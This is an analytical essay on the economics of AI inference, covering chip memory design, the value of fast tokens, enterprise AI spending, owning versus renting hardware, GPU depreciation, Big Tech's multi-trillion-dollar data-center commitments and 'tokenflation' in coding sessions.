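The saving is smaller for agents, which spend much of their time waiting for other software. If 20 of the 30 seconds go to a web search, doubling the decode speed only shortens the request to 25 seconds, and 250 caches remain. The operator can move idle caches to cheaper storage, and Pope says demand for such storage is growing because some tools, such as chip layout software, can run for hours.

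MatX is designing a chip with both kinds of memory, SRAM for the weights and HBM for the caches. Pope argues that this avoids sending results between racks, which Nvidia's two-rack design requires. It is an elegant answer to the same problem, but MatX still has to manufacture the chip in large numbers, and Pope said the doubt he hears most often is whether it can.

### The dispute over the value of speed

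Ben Thompson disagrees that fast tokens will stay valuable for most work. In Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), he distinguishes answering a person who is waiting from work that agents do with nobody watching. If a job runs overnight, it hardly matters whether a step takes one second or ten. Thompson expects agent inference to become by far the larger market. It will need a great deal of memory for context and history, but both the memory and the processors can be slower and cheaper. In that case, Nvidia's fast chips would no longer be worth their premium for most inference. He regards the need for fast inference in coding as temporary, because programmers check the work today but may not in the future.

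Programmers are now paying for speed. Xie and colleagues report that in April 2026, 80% of SemiAnalysis' own spending on AI went to the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, which cost six times the standard price. If the rest was spent at the standard price, about 40% of the tokens it bought were fast ones. Many of its engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode, even though the older model's fast mode had slowed from over 100 tokens per second to about 70, compared with 40 in standard mode. SemiAnalysis is one enthusiastic firm, but OpenAI has also agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras, whose enormous chips rely on SRAM too.

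This doesn't contradict Thompson, because these programmers are people waiting for an answer. Nvidia's objection is more relevant to him. An agent makes many calls in sequence, so the delays add up. Over 200 calls, saving nine seconds per call shortens the job by half an hour. That matters a lot to a company fixing a broken website, but hardly at all to one preparing a report for the next morning.

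Even if nobody minds waiting, requests that take ten times as long require ten times the memory for their caches, because by Little's law ten times as many are in progress. Slower memory therefore has to cost less than a tenth as much per gigabyte to save money on the caches, unless the extra time is mostly spent waiting for tools. Thompson gives no prices that would show whether it does. Sales of Groq's chips depend on whether slower memory saves money, but Lyons's case for several kinds of chip does not.

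## Who will pay for the data centers, and how long will the chips earn money?

Spending on these chips can keep growing only if they have customers beyond a few AI laboratories. In his June 2025 report for Creative Strategies, Lyons argued that ordinary businesses were about to become those customers. He had seen few signs of this a year earlier, when companies had mostly put their own name on a chat window that called OpenAI's models and were worried about made-up answers.

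Lyons thought reasoning models had made AI reliable enough for real work. A model that answers at once struggles when a job has several steps or some information is missing. A reasoning model can change its plan partway through, and its written steps help an employee see where it went wrong. But it also writes far more tokens, and businesses watch costs more closely than AI laboratories do. Lyons therefore expected businesses to need efficient AI factories, Nvidia's name for data centers that produce tokens. With downloadable models, businesses could build these on their own premises, next to their data.

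His first evidence came from Nvidia, which counted nearly 100 AI factory projects under way, twice as many as a year before. The average number of GPUs per project had also doubled, so the projects involved about four times as many GPUs. The customers included AT&T and Capital One, and Lyons reasoned that a phone company and a bank were unlikely to train large models. He was especially struck by Yum! Brands, which owns Taco Bell and KFC and planned to put Nvidia's AI into 500 restaurants that year. Fast food has thin margins, so the technology has to be worth its cost.

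### Dell as a check on Nvidia

Lyons wondered whether Nvidia had picked its best examples, so he turned to Dell, which builds servers around Nvidia's GPUs. He called Dell a good "ground truth" for business demand. Dell had taken $12.1 billion of orders for AI servers in one quarter, more than it had shipped in the previous financial year. Over 3,000 business customers were buying its AI systems.

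Dell is a better source than Nvidia because it deals with the buyers, but it isn't independent. It sells Nvidia's systems, so an order at Dell becomes an order at Nvidia, and both companies benefit from the same claims. Lyons also took Dell's use of the phrase "AI factory" as a sign that the whole industry had adopted it, although the brochure he cited was for the "Dell AI Factory with Nvidia".

Orders also don't show that the servers are in use. Dell shipped only $1.8 billion of AI servers that quarter, while its backlog grew from about $4 billion to $14.4 billion. At that rate of shipping, the backlog would have taken two years to clear. Some of the orders came from smaller cloud companies, which rent computers to others. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, said that possible future orders from businesses were growing faster than those from cloud companies. But in the remarks Lyons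 quoted, he did not say how much of the $12.1 billion came from each, so the 3,000 businesses may have bought most of it or very little.

Lyons was right that businesses would pay for AI, but a small minority of them pay for most of it. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites a report from Ramp, a corporate payments company, that the top 1% of spenders bring in about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that adoption was growing quickly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

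### Selling tokens and buying them

RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and token economics* reports that in March 2026 Jensen Huang said "every CEO in the world" would study their business using Nvidia's chart of throughput against token speed. As Sekar and Lyons discussed on the podcast, this analysis suits Anthropic but not most companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has to divide a limited budget between research, which produces next year's models, and inference, which earns this year's revenue. If he buys too little computing for inference, Anthropic earns less.

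Tractor makers and hotel chains have no such link between tokens and revenue. A hotel chain does not fill more rooms by doubling its token output, for example. Both kinds of company would rather do the same work with fewer tokens. Lyons had worked for a tractor maker and a large grocery retailer, so he had some experience of how such companies think about technology.

Lyons matched these two kinds of customer to Nvidia's sales, about 60% of which go to the five largest cloud and internet companies. He treated the other 40% as sales to ordinary businesses that needed a different sales pitch. That probably overstates the share of ordinary businesses, because Huang's description of the 40% included regional and national clouds, which also sell computing.

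The chart is incomplete even for a company that sells tokens. Lockwood (2026) points out in *GTC 2026 recap* that Nvidia's revenue projection leaves out the price of the chips and assumes they are busy all year. Lockwood thinks nobody will earn the projected $150 billion a year from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, though he accepts that they are a better buy than Blackwell.

Huang also predicted that every engineer would receive a token budget worth about half their base pay. Lyons sympathized, since he uses a $200-a-month Claude plan and joked that he would change jobs if an employer took it away. But one of his own programs had also used $50 of tokens by reprocessing all his data while he was away from his desk. A company could budget $5 million for the year and spend it in the first month. Lyons expected token budgets to catch on in Silicon Valley but not with finance chiefs in the Midwest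 or Europe. Sekar thought companies would treat AI more like software licenses and adjust the number each year.

Finance chiefs did step in to limit spending, and Roytburg reports that companies now steer employees toward cheaper models by default and that Microsoft canceled subscriptions to Claude Code. Huang had said that an engineer paid $500,000 a year should use $250,000 of tokens a year, or about $21,000 a month. Ramp's top 1% of firms spend about $7,200 per employee per month, and they cut that spending by nearly 10% in August 2026.

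The comparison is a little unfair to Huang because his target was for engineers, while Ramp's average covers all employees. If engineers make up a third of the staff and use nearly all the tokens, these firms have already reached his target. Lyons was right about how finance departments would react, but $86,000 per employee per year is still a very large amount to spend on software.

### Owning the machine

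Lyons suggested that a company could instead buy each engineering team a rack, or one of Nvidia's smaller DGX Station computers, and let the team use it as much as it can. The company would then know its costs in advance. In 2025 he had written favorably about Nvidia's RTX Pro servers, which hold eight air-cooled GPUs and fit into an ordinary company's server room. He acknowledged that these servers offer neither the highest throughput nor the lowest cost per token.

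Owning a machine makes the bill predictable, but it does not make tokens cheap. Suppose a machine costs $1 million a year to own and run. Ramp found that businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026. The machine therefore has to process about 1.5 trillion tokens a year to match that price:

$1,000,000 ÷ $0.68 per million tokens = 1.47 trillion tokens

That is about 47,000 tokens per second, day and night. If employees use the machine only during a 40-hour week, it has to process almost 200,000 per second in those hours. Most of these can be input tokens, which are cheaper to process, but few companies have that much work for one machine. Agents that run overnight would help by using the machine outside working hours.

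The price of rented tokens can also fall after a company has bought its machine. In March 2026 Ramp's average price was $1.15, so the same machine had to produce 870 billion tokens a year to break even. Six months later it had to produce 69% more. Part of the price drop came from customers switching to simpler models, which the machine's owner could also do, so the real disadvantage is smaller than 69%.

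A company with its own machine also has fewer models to choose from. It can run downloadable models and a few others, such as the version of Google's Gemini that Dell sells for private data centers. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models, though Ramp tracks payments, so it may miss companies that download a model for free. Lyons's proposal is probably best for companies with steady work or data they can't send elsewhere.

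Lyons had been interested since February 2025 in an even smaller kind of ownership, in which people run reasoning models on their own devices. DeepSeek had used its large reasoning model to write worked examples and then trained small models from Meta and Alibaba on them. The small models learned to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1-mini. Lyons called this the most important innovation in DeepSeek's paper because people could run the small models themselves, while o1-mini was available only through OpenAI.

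If laptops and phones did much of the world's reasoning, data centers would need fewer chips, so this innovation works against Lyons's larger argument. But memory bandwidth limits how fast these devices can reason. A model with 8 billion weights, stored as 4-bit numbers, takes 4 gigabytes. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second could produce at most 25 tokens per second, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than three minutes. That is fast enough for an occasional hard question but much too slow for an agent that calls the model 200 times. The tokens cost almost nothing, however, because the user has already bought the laptop.

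### How long does an old GPU earn money?

A company that buys GPUs has to know how many years they will earn money. Lyons argued in March 2025 that Hopper GPUs still have value despite Blackwell's much lower cost per token, comparing Hopper to an aging quarterback who no longer starts but can still be a backup or a coach. Laboratories can use older GPUs to prepare data, run small experiments and generate training examples for smaller models.

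Older GPUs can also serve customers when new ones are scarce, though the owner then accepts a lower profit or charges more. Lyons's example was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was very expensive and available only in some regions, partly because OpenAI had run out of GPUs. Huang said customers were still using Nvidia designs from 2016 and 2017. Lyons added that once a company has written off a GPU's purchase price, it can use the GPU "for free".

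An old GPU still needs electricity, space and repairs, which cost money. The owner has already spent the purchase price, so the GPU is worth running as long as it earns more than these running costs. If the data center has no spare power, the old GPU also has to earn more than a new one would with the same electricity, after subtracting the new one's purchase price.

In an invented example, an old GPU and a new one each draw one kilowatt. The old one rents for a dollar an hour and is in use half the time. The new one produces ten times as many tokens, which sell at the same price. Its purchase cost is derived from Reiner Pope's figures for Nvidia's chips and is spread over five years.

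| Per year | Old GPU | New GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,400 | $44,000 |
| Electricity, space and repairs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Purchase cost | already paid | $3,500 |
| Left over | $2,400 | $38,500 |

An owner with power to spare should run both the old GPU and the new one, while an owner without it should replace the old GPU if new ones are available. Lyons's argument therefore holds best when chips are scarcer than electricity, but Huang says that power limits a finished data center.

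The old GPU is also more vulnerable to falling prices. If new chips push the price of tokens down by 60%, the old GPU's revenue drops to about $1,800, which no longer covers its running costs. The new GPU still has about $12,000 left over.

Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70 to 80% in two years, or by roughly half each year. At that rate, a GPU earns over three quarters of its five-year revenue in the first two years, so any delay in starting it up is very expensive. Lockwood estimates the delay at a year, because OpenAI released its first model trained on GB200s more than a year after Microsoft got the first ones running. That estimate is reasonable for training, but a GPU that runs an existing model can start earning much sooner.

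GPUs may also wear out. Lyons noted that GPU problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions when Meta trained its Llama 3 model. But a GPU that causes an interruption may be repairable, and one fault during training can stop thousands of GPUs that are working together. A fault during inference affects fewer machines, but Lockwood points out that it still directly costs the owner revenue. Repairs to one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can also put the whole rack out of service.

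Lyons asked the largest buyers for better data, such as the share of their Hopper GPUs still in use after two years, three years and so on. With such figures, a company could distinguish GPUs that broke from those that still worked but no longer earned enough. It needs to know how many fall into each group when deciding whether to spread the purchase price over three years or six.

### Three trillion dollars of commitments

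By October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this was for leases that had not started yet, some 30 years long. The rest was for other orders, some unrelated to data centers. For comparison, four of the five had spent $1.1 trillion since 2023, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

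A 30-year lease covers the building and often the power supply, both of which will outlast several generations of GPUs. To keep the building useful, the tenant will have to replace the chips repeatedly, and most of that cost is probably not included in the $3 trillion.

The cloud companies expect to recover much of the money from AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion that customers have committed to the large cloud companies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. The two laboratories depend on their own customers, including the small group of firms that Ramp identified. If those firms cut back, the laboratories could struggle to pay the cloud companies, which would still owe rent on the buildings. Alphabet and Meta already spend more cash than they bring in.

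The broader economy does not yet show much return. Furman (2026), an economist at Harvard, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that American investment in data centers and their equipment is about $840 billion a year. This investment has raised GDP by only 0.3%, mostly because the equipment is imported. The 0.3% comes from building the data centers, whether or not anyone uses them. Furman also sees signs that using AI has made workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

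In July, Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percent to productivity since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). That would be worth roughly $170 billion a year, a fifth of what the country now invests annually. He is still optimistic. He thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI well, that most have not seriously tried, and that productivity growth could rise from 1.5% to 2.5% a year. After five years, the extra percentage point of growth would be worth about $1.7 trillion annually. Data center owners would receive only the share that customers pay them, and competition could make that share small.

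### What does a token buy?

Lyons used rising token counts as evidence of demand. The counts show that the chips are busy, but a customer can use more tokens without getting more done. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, calls this "tokenflation" in TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026).

Potts co-founded Bigspin, a company that studies how people use AI. Bigspin's *The Decline of Token-Level Purchasing Power* (2026) measures how much output tokens buy, the way economists measure inflation. Its basket of goods is programming output, such as lines of code, files changed and notes saved for later use. The study covers 5,851 coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 between February and April 2026. By mid-April, a dollar's worth of tokens bought what 23 cents' worth had bought in February, so the same output took more than four times as many tokens.

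This result covers one model over ten weeks, and Bigspin doesn't know the full cause. It suspects that the model used more of its tokens for thinking and explanation. Those tokens may have been wasted, or programmers may have been giving the model harder problems, in which case each line of code could be worth more. The share of code still in place four days later rose from 90% to 95%, a small sign of better quality that Bigspin included in its calculation.

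Tokenflation benefits a company that charges by the token, at least until its customers notice. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would like to charge business customers for completed work instead. OpenAI would then bear the cost of every unnecessary token, giving it the same reason as Lyons's tractor maker to use fewer.
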